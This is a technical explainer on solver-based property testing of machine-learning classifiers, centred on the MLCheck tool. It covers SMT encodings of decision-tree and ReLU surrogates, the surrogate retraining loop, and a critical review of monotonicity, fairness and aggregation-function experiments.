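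Monotonicity also compares two inputs, and Sharma and Wehrheim distinguish two versions. A model is *weakly* monotone in feature $i$ if raising that feature while keeping all the others the same never lowers the prediction. To look for a violation, the tester adds

$$x_i \leq x'_i \ \land\ \bigwedge_{j \neq i} (x_j = x'_j) \ \land\ M(x) > M(x')$$

with the surrogate in the place of $M$. *Strong* monotonicity drops the middle part and lets the other features change freely.

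The strong version is much more demanding than it looks. If two applicants have equal incomes, each income is at most the other, so strong monotonicity in income requires each loan to be at most the other, and the loans must be equal. A model is therefore strongly monotone in income only if its predictions depend on nothing else. Nearly every useful loan model violates this property, so finding a violation reveals little about the model. Sharma and Wehrheim note that "monotonicity" in the literature usually means the weak version, which they use for their main comparison.

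Robustness, the requirement that nearly identical inputs get the same answer, has a similar problem. Any classifier that gives both answers somewhere on a continuous range has a boundary, and two inputs just on either side of it will violate the property. Athavale and colleagues avoid this by adding a condition to the "if" part: at least one of the two inputs must get its answer with a confidence above a chosen level $\kappa$. A pair of borderline applicants no longer counts as a violation, but a confident "grant" next to a "refuse" still does.

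### Solving the loan tree

The loan tree should treat the two groups alike. The tester writes its formula twice and adds

$$\mathit{income}_1 = \mathit{income}_2 \ \land\ \mathit{group}_1 \neq \mathit{group}_2 \ \land\ \mathit{class}_1 \neq \mathit{class}_2,$$

together with the condition that each group variable is 0 or 1.

If the shared income is below 30, $s_1$ is true in both copies and both applicants get a refusal. At 40 or more, both get the loan. Only incomes in between can satisfy the last condition. Suppose the solver returns an income of 35, with the first applicant in group 0 and the second in group 1. The other variables then have these values:

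| Variable | Applicant 1 (group 0) | Applicant 2 (group 1) |
|---|---|---|
| $s_0$ | true | true |
| $s_1$ | false | false |
| $s_2$ | true | true |
| $s_3$ | true | false |
| $s_4$ | false | true |
| $s_5$ | false | true |
| $s_6$ | false | false |
| class | grant | refuse |

This pair is a candidate that the tester can try on the model under test. If the tree lacked the extra rule for group 1, the solver would return "unsatisfiable".

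Any income of at least 30 and below 40 would have worked, and the tester doesn't control which one the solver returns. In Sharma and Wehrheim's example, Z3 returned an income of exactly 30 and contract lengths of 9 and 10, all right at the tree's splits. Such answers are common because solvers usually handle linear constraints with the simplex method, which tends to set variables to their bounds. The tree learned its splits from a sample, so the true boundary of the model under test may be at 31 or 28, and a candidate at exactly 30 is more likely to be spurious than one at 35.

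### Solving the small network

The example network should be monotone: if it accepts an applicant with input $x$, it should also accept one with a higher input $x'$. The tester writes two copies and adds

$$x \leq x' \ \land\ \mathit{score} \geq 2 \ \land\ \mathit{score}' < 2 .$$

Each copy has two ReLUs and so four on/off patterns. One of them is impossible, since $h_2$ is on only when $x \geq 4$ and $h_1$ is off only when $x < 0$. In each of the other three, the score is a simple linear expression:

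| Units on | Range of $x$ | Score | Accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | $x < 0$ | $0$ | never |
| $h_1$ | $0 \leq x < 4$ | $x$ | from 2 |
| $h_1$ and $h_2$ | $x \geq 4$ | $8 - x$ | up to 6 |

The network therefore accepts inputs from 2 to 6 and rejects all others. The first copy must accept $x$ and the second must reject a higher $x'$, so $x$ must be from 2 to 6 and $x'$ must be above 6. One solution is $x = 3$ and $x' = 7$. At 3, the hidden units output 3 and 0, the score is 3, and the network accepts. At 7, they output 7 and 3, the score is 1, and the network rejects.

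A solver uses much the same method as this table. It guesses whether some units are on or off, solves the linear constraints that remain, and backtracks when they contradict each other.

### What makes a formula costly

With two units per copy, the cases fit in a small table. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) point out that a formula with $n$ ReLUs can force a solver to split the problem into $2^n$ cases, and that this also happens in practice, so the plain encoding works only for very small networks. They also prove that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every instance, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

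If the user chooses a network as the surrogate instead of the default tree, MLCheck by default uses one with two hidden layers of ten units each. A fairness or monotonicity query compares two inputs, so it needs two copies of the network, which together have 40 ReLUs and up to $2^{40}$ patterns, about a trillion. The solver can usually discard many patterns at once, as with the impossible one above, but a query about pairs is still much harder than a query about single inputs.

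Trees give the solver far fewer combinations to check. An input reaches exactly one leaf, so two copies of a tree with $L$ leaves have $L^2$ pairs of leaves. The largest tree that Sharma and Wehrheim list has 4,673 nodes and therefore 2,337 leaves, which makes about 5.5 million pairs. For each pair, the solver only has to check whether the two leaves' boxes contain suitable inputs.

The length of a formula is a poor guide to its solving time. Eleftheriadis and colleagues encoded two networks in one formula and used Z3 to look for an input on which they disagree. For two identical networks with 2,000 hidden units each, the formula had 6.3 million variables, and Z3 proved in about eight minutes that the networks agree. The researchers then compared a network with only ten hidden units to a copy in which they had changed two of the 7,960 weights and biases at random. This formula had about 32,000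 variables, but Z3 gave no answer within the ten-minute limit. Presumably Z3 could simplify the first formula because its two halves were the same expression, but the small changes in the second meant it had to work through the cases. The two copies in a fairness query have the same weights but different inputs, so this simplification is unlikely to help much there.

Eleftheriadis and colleagues also found that Z3 usually needs much less time to find a solution than to prove that none exists, which suits testers, who want violations more than proofs. On networks that look for three 1s in a row among ten bits, Z3 took about a second or less to find an input on which the two networks gave different outputs, for all eight pairs tested. Proofs that two networks' outputs always stay within a given distance of each other, or that the networks always choose the same class, took between 35 seconds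 and nine minutes, and some attempts did not succeed.

But a solver can also run out of time when violations exist. Baheri and Laguna Peralta (2026), in *Can We Formally Verify Neural PDE Surrogates?*, used Z3 to check ten networks, with 85 to 117 parameters, that imitate a physics simulation of a substance spreading through a fluid. They asked whether a network could ever predict a negative concentration. Z3 reached an answer for all six networks without ReLUs. For the four with ReLUs, it found one violation and ran out of time on the other three, even with as few as 16 ReLUs. A simple search that repeatedly adjusts the input to lower the output found violations in all four.

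The solving time also depends on the property. Baheri and Laguna Peralta also asked whether the networks could predict an increase in the total amount of the substance, and Z3 found violations in all ten within seconds. The number of ReLUs thus limits the worst-case solving time, but it doesn't predict the time for a given query.

Specialised solvers may be able to avoid some of the work for properties that need two copies of a network. VNN-LIB is a standard language for giving such solvers queries about neural networks. Its first version allowed only one network per query, so users had to merge the two copies into a single file, which hid that they were the same network. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) lets a query declare that one network is equal to another. A solver that has worked out the possible range of a unit's output in one copy can then reuse it in the other. The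 encodings described here do not give this information to Z3, which is a general-purpose solver.

### Staying within linear arithmetic

All the constraints so far are *linear*, which means they multiply variables only by constants and never by each other. A trained network's weights are constants, so multiplying a unit's output by a weight is allowed. Some properties that look non-linear can be rewritten as linear ones. For a positive income, "debt divided by income is below 0.4" becomes "debt is below 0.4 times income". But a property that multiplies two inputs, such as price and quantity, makes the formula non-linear. According to Albarghouthi, the best known methods for such polynomial formulas can take doubly exponential time. This was a drawback of Meinke's polynomial surrogates.

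Activation functions with exponentials are even harder to handle. The *sigmoid*, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, maps any number into the range between 0 and 1, and Eleftheriadis and colleagues note that most solvers cannot handle it. The difficulty goes beyond missing features in today's solvers. In *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) prove that an algorithm that always gives a correct answer for networks with sigmoids and similar functions exists if and only if one exists for all statements about real numbers with addition, multiplication and the exponential function. Alfred Tarski asked in the 1950s whether an algorithm for such statements exists, and the question was still open when they wrote.

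A tester can replace the sigmoid with a simpler approximation. Albarghouthi divides its curve into boxes. For an input between 0 and 1, for example, the formula allows any output between 0.5 and 0.73. The solver may then return a solution that relies on an output the sigmoid never produces for that input, so the solution may not be a real violation. This is a serious problem for verification but matters less in testing, because the tester can check each candidate by running the model under test. Coarse boxes could still produce so many spurious candidates that the search becomes useless.

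It is usually better to train a surrogate that uses only ReLU activations. The surrogate has to imitate the outputs of the model under test, but it can use different activation functions.

The *softmax* function, which many classifiers use to turn their outputs $z_1, \dots, z_m$ into probabilities, is easier to avoid:

$$\mathrm{softmax}(z)_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} .$$

The softmax never changes which output is the largest, so a formula about only the predicted class can leave it out. The formula must account for the softmax if the property also involves confidence, as Athavale and colleagues' version of robustness does. They replace the softmax with a linear approximation and prove a bound on the approximation's error.

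### Rounding the weights

Even linear constraints become slow to solve when their numbers have many digits. Z3 calculates with exact fractions, and each step of the simplex method combines several of them, so the numerators and denominators can grow quickly. MLCheck limits the surrogate's weights and biases to values from −10 to 10 with three decimal places, so they enter the formula as short fractions. Sharma and colleagues chose these limits after trying several others.

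Rounding changes the surrogate slightly. Suppose training had given the small network a weight of −1.9996 on $h_2$, and rounding made it −2. The unrounded network accepts inputs up to about 6.0008, but the rounded one only up to 6. The solver could then return $x = 3$ and $x' = 6.0005$ as a candidate, although the unrounded network accepts both.

This cannot produce a false confirmed test, because the tester runs every candidate on the model under test, with its original, unrounded weights. If that model also accepts 6.0005, the candidate is spurious and the tester has wasted two runs. The same check catches spurious candidates that arise because the solver calculates exactly, whereas a real network rounds at every step.

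Rounding can also hide violations, and no later check catches that. If the unrounded surrogate breaks the property only in a narrow range of inputs, the rounded one may satisfy it everywhere, so the solver returns no candidate to run. With three decimals this is probably rare compared with the errors a twenty-unit network makes anyway, but Sharma and colleagues do not report how often the rounded and unrounded surrogates disagree.

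## Checking candidates and retraining the surrogate

Once the solver returns a candidate, the tester has to run it on the model under test. MLCheck, a tool by Sharma and colleagues, automates this check and uses the results to improve the surrogate.

### The steps of MLCheck

The user supplies the model under test, along with the Assume and Assert calls that state the property. Each call contains a condition as text, followed by the values of any Python variables in it. Unlike many tools for property-based testing, MLCheck needs no generator functions, because the solver returns only inputs that satisfy the assumptions. The property has to be about particular inputs rather than probabilities, so a user can't use MLCheck to test whether a model grants loans to men and women equally often.

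MLCheck then works as follows:

1. Draw random inputs, run the model under test on them, and save each input with the model's answer as training data.
2. Train the surrogate on these data.
3. Translate the surrogate and the negated property into a formula.
4. Ask Z3 for a solution. The input values in it are the first candidate.
5. Add constraints that exclude the solutions found so far, and ask again to get more candidates.
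6. Run the model under test on every candidate and put the confirmed ones in the test suite. Wherever the model's answer differs from the surrogate's, add the input and the model's answer to the training data.
7. After collecting several spurious candidates, return to step 2. Stop when the number of samples reaches a maximum that the user has set.

Sharma and colleagues set this maximum to 1,000 in their experiments. The earlier monotonicity tester by Sharma and Wehrheim uses the same loop but stops at the first confirmed test and retrains only if a whole batch of candidates has failed. *Property-Driven Black-Box Testing of Numeric Functions* (Sharma, Melnikov and colleagues, 2023) extends MLCheck to functions that output a number, and this version also stops at the first confirmed test.

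### Two rounds on a loan tree

The loan tree in the fairness example refuses everyone with an income below 30 and members of group 1 with an income below 40. Suppose it is a surrogate for a network that refuses group 0 below 31 and group 1 below 37. The network treats the groups differently at incomes from 31 up to 37, but the tree does so from 30 up to 40.

The solver returns an income of 30 for both applicants. The tree grants the loan to the applicant in group 0 and refuses the other, but the network refuses both, so the candidate is spurious. The tree was wrong only about the applicant in group 0, who now joins the training data with the answer "refuse".

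Common tree-learning programs put a split halfway between two neighbouring values in the training data. If the next higher income in the data is 34, the split at 30 moves to 32. The solver now returns an income of 32. The network grants this loan in group 0 and refuses it in group 1, so the second candidate is a confirmed test.

### What retraining changes

Every spurious candidate provides at least one new training example. If the network agreed with the surrogate on all the candidate's inputs, it would break the property too, and the candidate would be a confirmed test.

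A confirmed test can also expose errors in the surrogate. Suppose the surrogate grants a loan to the first applicant and refuses the second, while the network does the reverse. The network is still unfair, but the surrogate is wrong about both applicants.

The label on each new example is the network's answer, as in the first round of training. The general algorithm in Rahman and Eisty's review instead labels training inputs with the output the specification requires. That would not work here, because a fairness property doesn't determine the right decision for any single applicant.

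Whether retraining gets rid of a spurious candidate depends on the surrogate. If the learning program keeps splitting a tree until each leaf contains only one answer, the tree reproduces every training example, so the same candidate cannot come back. With a network of twenty hidden units, one new example among a thousand may barely change the weights, and the solver may then return the same candidate or one very close to it.

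Sharma and Wehrheim collect a batch of candidates before retraining because they consider retraining computationally intensive. But all candidates in a batch come from the same surrogate, so they may be spurious for the same reason. In the example above, incomes of 30, 30.2 and 30.4 would all have failed because the tree's split was too low, so the second and third would have added little information. Sharma and Wehrheim suggest incremental learning, which updates the tree instead of rebuilding it, as a future improvement.

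Experiments with automata suggest using the solver before the surrogate is as accurate as possible. *Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection* (Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) compared checking every intermediate automaton with checking only the final one, using 77 models of real protocol implementations and controllers. Where the learner could recover the complete model, checking every automaton found violations with 3.4% of the queries needed when checking only the final one. On a set of industrial benchmarks where it could not, checking every automaton detected 94% of the violations. The same reasoning applies to trees and small networks, because a false alarm from a rough surrogate takes only a run or two of the model under test to rule out, and a real violation makes further learning unnecessary.

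### Getting several tests from one surrogate

The simplest way to get another candidate is to exclude the previous one and call the solver again. In Sharma and Wehrheim's loan example, Z3's first candidate had contracts of length 9 and 10. When they excluded 9 as the first contract length, Z3 returned 8, then 7, and so on.

These near-copies are expected because the new constraint removes only one value, and nothing in the formula favours solutions far from earlier ones. If the feature is real-valued, the solver can satisfy the constraint by changing it by a tiny amount.

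A single region can contain many violations that come from the same fault. All weak-monotonicity violations on this tree have a first contract below 10, a second contract of at least 10, and a shared income of at least 30 and below 50. If contracts and incomes are whole numbers and contracts run from 0 to 20, there are $10 \times 11 \times 20 = 2{,}200$ such pairs. All of them fall in the same two leaves, so a tester limited to 1,000 samples could use them all on one fault.

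Sharma and Wehrheim's other strategy borrows from dynamic symbolic execution and reverses the conditions on the two applicants' paths one at a time. The first applicant's path has the conditions "contract below 10" and "income at least 30", and the second's has "contract at least 10" and "income below 50". For each of these four conditions, the solver looks for a violation in which that condition is false.

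With weak monotonicity, all four searches on this tree fail, because the violations all use the same two leaves. With strong monotonicity, the applicants' incomes can differ, and two of the four searches succeed. Each returns two applicants, the first of whom has the higher income and gets the larger loan. Both applicants have long contracts in one result and short contracts in the other. Together with the original candidate, these results cover all three pairs of leaves that can break the property.

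Sharma and Wehrheim compared the strategies by *detection rate*, the number of confirmed tests divided by the number of tests. For strong monotonicity, reversing conditions did at least as well as excluding values on many types of classifier. For weak monotonicity, it was the other way round. The highest rates were only 0.5 for strong monotonicity and 0.25 for weak monotonicity. The detection rate counts every confirmed near-copy as a separate success, so it does not show which strategy finds more distinct faults.

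A tester could avoid most of these copies by excluding the pair of leaves instead of the values. In the fairness example, the first applicant reached node 3 and the second reached node 5, so the extra constraint would be

$$\neg\bigl(s_3^{(1)} \land s_5^{(2)}\bigr),$$

where the superscripts mark the two copies of the tree. Every further solution then comes from a different pair of leaves. But the tester should do this only after a confirmed test. The spurious candidate at an income of 30 reached the same two leaves as the real violation at 32, so excluding these leaves after the first failure would have ruled out the real violation until the next retraining.

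Automata can also be used to generate more tests. *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) describes generalising a violating sequence by "pumping" it, or repeating a stretch that returns the automaton to the same state. The automaton gives the longer sequences the same result as the original, but the network may not, so each one must still be run on the network.

### What a confirmed test proves

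A confirmed test is a real violation, even if the surrogate was inaccurate, as long as the model always gives the same answer to the same input. If its output is partly random, two identical applicants could get different decisions, so running each one once is weak evidence of a violation.

The numbers the model receives must also satisfy the property's assumptions. If a property covers only incomes below 30, Z3 could return an exact fraction so close to 30 that the computer rounds it to 30 before running the model. The rounded input then no longer satisfies the assumption.

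The check also confirms only a violation of the property as the user wrote it. Sharma and colleagues' printed program for fairness loops over range(0, f_size − 1), where f_size is the number of features, and in Python this range leaves out the last feature. If the program ran as printed, two applicants could differ in both sex and the last feature, say income, and MLCheck would report any difference in their loans as unfair. This may be only a misprint, but running the model under test cannot catch such a mistake, because the check uses the same faulty property.

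### What "no solution" proves

An unsatisfiable formula shows that the current surrogate satisfies the property, but the model under test may still violate it. In Sharma and Wehrheim's experiments, the search ended at once for seven of the 90 models because the first tree was already monotone. They note that such a run counts as zero failed attempts in their measure of efficiency, so a search that gives up immediately scores well.

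Retraining can even make the surrogate lose a real violation. Take the same network, which refuses group 0 below 31 and group 1 below 37, and suppose the training data contain only two applicants:

| Applicant | Group | Income | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50 | grant |
| 2 | 1 | 36 | refuse |

A tree can separate these two by group alone, granting every loan in group 0 and refusing every loan in group 1. The solver returns a pair of applicants with an income of 20. The network refuses both, so the applicant from group 0 joins the training data as a refusal. A single split at an income of 43 now fits all three examples. The new tree treats both groups alike, so the solver finds no solution and the search ends, but the network still treats the groups differently at incomes from 31 up to 37.

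Real training sets are much larger, but the weakness remains. The solver finds inputs where the surrogate violates the property, so the loop can correct false alarms there. The loop has no direct way to find inputs where the surrogate satisfies the property but the model violates it.

Methods for automata deal with this by continuing to test after the solver or model checker finds nothing. In the procedure that Pellen and colleagues evaluate, a testing program then searches for disagreements between the automaton and the system, and learning continues if it finds one. If it finds none, the procedure reports only that it found no evidence of a violation. Pellen and colleagues point out that a tester can't be sure a learned model is correct without strong and usually unrealistic assumptions, such as a known limit on the number of states. *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*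 instead uses random samples from the network itself when the model checker finds no violation, which gives statistical evidence but no proof.

MLCheck could add either kind of check. It could also test the property on the inputs it already runs for training, which Sharma and Wehrheim mention but don't do. Pellen and colleagues check the property on every query that the learner sends to the system and report any violation at once. For a rule such as "every dog is an animal", checking the training inputs would take almost no extra computation. It would help less with fairness, because two random applicants are unlikely to match on everything except sex.

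### When to stop

Stopping at the first confirmed test makes sense if the only question is whether the model breaks the property. A developer who wants to repair the model usually needs more tests, preferably ones that expose different faults.

A sample budget limits the amount of testing but does not justify any conclusion about the model. If 1,000 random inputs produce no violation, the bound that Mayr and colleagues use implies, with 95% confidence, that at most about 0.3% of inputs violate the property. The bound does not hold after 1,000 spurious candidates, because the solver chose those inputs rather than sampling them at random.

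Sharma and Wehrheim's tester also stops when a round produces no new candidates. Usually this means the surrogate satisfies the property. But the tester discards candidates it has already tried, so it also stops if the solver returns only old ones. In that case the surrogate still violates the property, and retraining has failed to correct it.

A tester can also continue until the surrogate reaches a chosen fidelity. Combined with "no solution", this does justify a conclusion. Suppose that the surrogate has the property everywhere and disagrees with the model on a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs from a distribution $D$. If a single input breaks the property on the model, the two must disagree on that input, since otherwise the surrogate would break the property too. So

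$$\Pr_{x \sim D}[\,M \text{ breaks the property on } x\,] \leq \varepsilon .$$

For a property of pairs of inputs, at least one of the two answers must differ, so the limit is $2\varepsilon$ if each input follows $D$.

However, measuring fidelity takes no fewer model runs than testing the property directly. If the surrogate and the model agree on 1,000 random inputs, $\varepsilon$ is at most about 0.3% with 95% confidence. If the model instead satisfies the property on 1,000 random inputs, the same limit applies to its violation rate, without any surrogate. But the runs used to measure fidelity can be reused for every property that the surrogate satisfies. Neither approach rules out violations rarer than the limit, which are the ones a solver would be most useful for finding.

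### Comparison with abstraction refinement

The loop resembles *counterexample-guided abstraction refinement*, a method for proving that a program or circuit has a property. In *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement*, Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues replace the system with a simpler *abstraction* and check the property on that. If they find a violation, they test whether the original system can produce it. If it can't, the violation is spurious, and they make the abstraction more detailed to rule it out.

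They illustrate this with a traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. The abstraction merges green and yellow into one state, "go". Because green leads to yellow, "go" can lead to itself, so the abstract light could stay on "go" forever and break the rule that it always returns to red. The real light cannot do this, so the violation is spurious, and separating green and yellow again removes it.

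This abstraction can do everything the real light can do, and more, so if the abstraction has the property, the real light must have it too. But a learned surrogate has no such relation to the model under test, so the property may hold for the surrogate but not for the model, or the reverse.

Verifiers can build abstractions of neural networks if they know the weights. Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, merge units in such a way that the smaller network's output is never below the original's. Take a network with the output

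$$N(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(2x).$$

The second unit's output is never smaller than the first's, so replacing the first unit with a copy of the second gives an upper bound on $N$, $\bar N(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x)$, which needs only one unit. For inputs from 0 to 1, $\bar N$ is at most 4, which proves that $N$ never exceeds 5. But if the property requires an output of at most 3.5, $\bar N$ violates it at $x = 1$, where it outputs 4. The original network outputs 3 there, so the violation is spurious, and the verifier splits the merged unit again.

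*An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) explains that enough refinements lead back to the original network, so this process eventually ends with either a proof or a real violation, although checking the original network may take too long in practice. Retraining a surrogate has no such end point, because a tree or a twenty-unit network may never match the model under test exactly.

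A black-box tester cannot build an abstraction with the same guarantee. Unless the tester has tried every input, a different model could give the same outputs on all the tested inputs and still violate the property on an untested one. To rule this out, the tester would need to know something more about the model, such as its weights or a limit on how quickly its output can change with its input.

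## What the solver-based method has found

The model under test can have violations even if its surrogate has none, so the case for using a solver depends on the violations that it finds and other testers miss. Nearly all the published evidence comes from the researchers who built the tools.

### Monotonicity

Sharma and Wehrheim trained nine kinds of classifier on each of ten public data sets, giving them 90 models to test. Eight kinds came from scikit-learn, a standard Python library. The ninth was LightGBM, with a setting meant to make its models monotone. For each data set, they chose a group of features that ought to raise the prediction. In the Adult census records, where the model predicts whether someone earns at least $50,000, the group is age, education level, weekly working hours and capital gains.

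They tested weak monotonicity for the whole group at once, so the second person in a pair could be higher on several of these features. A violation of this group property implies a violation in a single feature, because if we turn the first person into the second by raising one feature at a time, the prediction must fall at some step.

Sharma and Wehrheim compared their tester with their own version of adaptive random testing and with Hypothesis, a Python tool for property-based testing. Each method could try about 1,000 pairs per model, and they ran everything ten times. The table shows in how many models each method found a violation, out of ten per classifier:

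| Classifier | Property-based | Adaptive random | Solver-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Nearest neighbours | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Random forest | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| Support vector machine | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| Logistic regression | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| AdaBoost | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| Gradient boosting | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| Naive Bayes | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| LightGBM | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| All 90 models | 42 | 58 | 68 |

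The LightGBM algorithm is designed to prevent violations, so they must be rare in its models, and neither random method found any. The solver-based tester found violations in two of these models, after retraining its tree an average of 35 times for one and 18 times for the other.

Elsewhere, the solver-based method has only a modest advantage over adaptive random testing. The three methods together found violations in 77 models, including nine where only a random method succeeded. The solver-based tester found no violation in two of the ten neural networks, those trained on the ERA and ESL data sets, but at least one random method found a violation in the ERA network.

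The solver-based tester was also the fastest on every model, even including the time to train the tree. But adaptive random testing spends most of its time choosing tests, so its slowness is little evidence that random testing in general is slow. Sharma and Wehrheim did not include plain random testing with the same running time, though it could have tried many more pairs.

They also report that their method needs the fewest tests before the first violation. This count leaves out the runs used to label the tree's training data, and they don't state how many there were. The comparison could look quite different if it included every run of the model.

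### Fairness

In *Automatic Fairness Testing of Machine Learning Models*, Sharma and Wehrheim (2020) used the same method to test fairness and reported that it was more effective than existing fairness testers. The later MLCheck experiments provide more detailed results.

Sharma and colleagues used the Adult data and German Credit, a set of 1,000 loan applicants, with sex as the sensitive feature. They trained six classifiers on each dataset, two of them with "fair-aware" algorithms designed to avoid discrimination. They compared MLCheck with two specialised tools, SG and AEQUITAS. SG, the tool by Aggarwal and colleagues, explores local decision-tree paths. AEQUITAS, from *Automated Directed Fairness Testing* (2018), samples inputs at random and then searches near the discriminatory ones.

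The table gives the mean number of unfair pairs over 20 runs, with MLCheck using its default surrogate, a decision tree:

| Data | Classifier | MLCheck | SG | AEQUITAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Logistic regression | 102.3 | 30.2 | 90.8 |
| Adult | Decision tree | 214.0 | 225.5 | 112.0 |
| Adult | Naive Bayes | 38.4 | 23.8 | 0 |
| Adult | Random forest | 166.1 | 19.8 | 158.0 |
| Adult | Fair-aware 1 | 0 | could not run | could not run |
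| Adult | Fair-aware 2 | 80.9 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Credit | Logistic regression | 144.7 | 63.4 | 63.0 |
| Credit | Decision tree | 396.2 | 239.3 | 18.7 |
| Credit | Naive Bayes | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Credit | Random forest | 154.6 | 251.4 | 10.2 |
| Credit | Fair-aware 1 | 0 | could not run | could not run |
| Credit | Fair-aware 2 | 120.9 | 2.5 | 1.8 |

With a small neural network as the surrogate, MLCheck found more pairs in the naive Bayes models (69.6 and 39.4) and a few in the first fair-aware models (5.7 and 19.9).

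Sharma and colleagues write that MLCheck found the most pairs in every case except the random forest on Adult. But in their own figures, MLCheck is slightly ahead on that forest. It falls behind in two other cases, the decision tree on Adult and the random forest on German Credit, where SG found more.

MLCheck's lead of eight pairs over AEQUITAS on the Adult forest could easily be due to chance, because the standard error of MLCheck's mean, which indicates how far the mean could be off by chance, is about 22. Its deficit on the Adult decision tree could also easily be due to chance, but SG's lead on the German Credit forest is too large to explain this way.

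The means can also hide very uneven results. On the German Credit forest, AEQUITAS has a mean of 10.2 and a standard error of 9.1. With 20 runs, this is possible only if a single run produced at least four-fifths of all the pairs. (A footnote in the paper divides the standard deviation by the number of runs instead of its square root, but no set of 20 counts could produce these figures under that formula.)

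MLCheck's clearest success is on the second fair-aware algorithm, where it found at least twenty times as many pairs as either competitor. As with LightGBM, its advantage is largest where violations are probably rare. The exact ratio is less informative, because the totals include near-copies of the same violation and depend on how long each tool runs. Sharma and colleagues state a limit of 1,000 samples for MLCheck but none for SG or AEQUITAS.

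### Relationships between concepts

Sharma and colleagues also tested classifiers that assign several labels to one input. They took entities such as people and places from DBpedia, a database of facts extracted from Wikipedia, and used an existing algorithm to turn each entity into 50 numbers. They made six data sets of 450 entities and trained a neural network and a random forest on each. For every model, they tested one "is-a" rule, such as "every actor is a person", and two rules that each forbid a pair of labels from occurring together.

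This makes 18 combinations of model and rule for the networks and 18 for the forests. In the networks, MLCheck found violations in 16 combinations and Hypothesis in 12. Hypothesis succeeded in all 20 runs in those 12, so the violations were common enough to find without a surrogate. The other four combinations came from two networks in which Hypothesis never found a violation, while MLCheck with a decision tree found one in 80% to 100% of its runs.

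In the forests, Hypothesis found no violations, and MLCheck found them for only one combination, in 20% of its runs with a network surrogate.

The forests may simply have had almost no violations to find. In a standard random forest that predicts all the labels together, each leaf of each tree stores the share of its training examples with each label. Let $d_t$ and $a_t$ be the shares of dogs and animals in the leaf of tree $t$ that an input reaches. If every dog in the training data is also an animal, then $d_t \leq a_t$ in every leaf, and so the averages over all $T$ trees satisfy

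$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t d_t \ \leq\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_t a_t .$$

The forest assigns a label when the label's average share is above one half, so it can never assign "dog" without "animal". For two labels that never occur together, the shares in each leaf add up to at most 1, so their averages cannot both be above one half. A neural network lacks these guarantees because it computes the scores for "dog" and "animal" with separate output weights, and nothing keeps the scores consistent on inputs far from the training examples.

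Sharma and colleagues do not say whether they built their forests this way, but the one combination with violations shows that the argument fails for at least some of the forests. They may have trained a separate forest for each label, or some entity in the training data may have had two labels that should exclude each other.

### Why an empty result is hard to read

Without an argument of this kind, a tester who finds no violation cannot tell whether the model has the property or the search missed a violation. Sharma and colleagues note that they did not know in advance which of their models satisfied the properties, so they can compare how many violations different tools find, but not what share of the faulty models each tool detects.

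The 20% result leaves unclear how often MLCheck misses violations. Sharma and colleagues list randomness in training the models under test as one reason their figures vary. If they trained a new forest for each run, perhaps only four of the 20 forests had a violation and MLCheck found all four. If they used the same forest throughout, MLCheck missed the violation in 16 of the 20 runs.

The monotonicity experiments leave less doubt because all three methods received the same models. Each method missed violations in some models that another method proved faulty. The 13 models in which no method found a violation could therefore be monotone or contain faults that all three missed. Eight of them are LightGBM models, for which either explanation is plausible.

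The researchers could have established the ground truth for some of the simpler models, such as decision trees, by encoding the model under test and checking it directly with the solver. They could also have planted known faults in models and counted how many each tool detected.

### Aggregation functions

An aggregation function combines several numbers into one, as an average or a maximum does. In 2022, Sharma and colleagues extended MLCheck to numerical outputs and tested four learned aggregation functions for 11 properties. The properties include monotonicity, symmetry (the order of the inputs doesn't matter), idempotency (combining equal numbers returns that number) and internality (the result lies between the smallest and the largest input). The baseline was again Hypothesis.

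| Learned function | Properties violated, found by MLCheck | Properties violated, found by Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| L-OWA | 5 | 5 |
| L-Uni | 6 | 2 |
| LAF | 10 | 9 |
| DeepSet | 10 | 7 |
| Total | 31 | 23 |

These totals are the sums of the individual results. The published totals are 30 and 22 because each counts one violation too few for DeepSet. Either way, MLCheck found every violation that Hypothesis found and eight more, four of them in L-Uni.

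Some of these violations are not faults. A conjunctive function is usually defined as one that never returns more than its smallest input, and a disjunctive function as one that never returns less than its largest. No function can meet both definitions when its inputs differ, so each of the four functions had to violate at least one. An ordinary average violates both without being faulty.

Neither tool found a violation of symmetry. This is unsurprising for DeepSet, a neural-network design in which the order of the inputs cannot matter because it adds up a contribution from each one. Sharma and colleagues also mark the combinations in which the property holds, which makes it easier to interpret a failure to find violations than in the earlier experiments.

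### How few of the models are neural networks

The experiments on monotonicity, fairness, concept relationships and aggregation functions cover 118 models. Only 17 of them are clearly neural networks: ten in the monotonicity study, six in the concept experiments and DeepSet. The MLCheck fairness experiments include none, so the comparison with SG and AEQUITAS provides no direct evidence about neural networks.

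The networks are also small. Those in the monotonicity study have 4 to 24 inputs, and those in the concept experiments have 50. MLCheck's separate trojan experiment adds 32 networks, each with about 11,000 weights and biases, for images of 10 by 10 pixels. Sharma and colleagues do not claim that the method will work for image classifiers in general, because the solver would have difficulty with thousands of features.

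### Testing the property directly

A surrogate is useful only if it saves more runs of the model under test than it requires. If a share $p$ of the random pairs that meet the property's assumptions violate the property, direct testing needs $1/p$ pairs on average to find a violation, or $2/p$ runs, since each pair takes two. If training the surrogate takes 1,000 runs, direct testing needs fewer runs on average whenever $p$ is above 0.2%, even if the model under test always confirms the solver's first candidate as a violation. At one violation in a million pairs, direct testing needs about two million runs on average, and a surrogate could save nearly all of them if it reproduces the violation.

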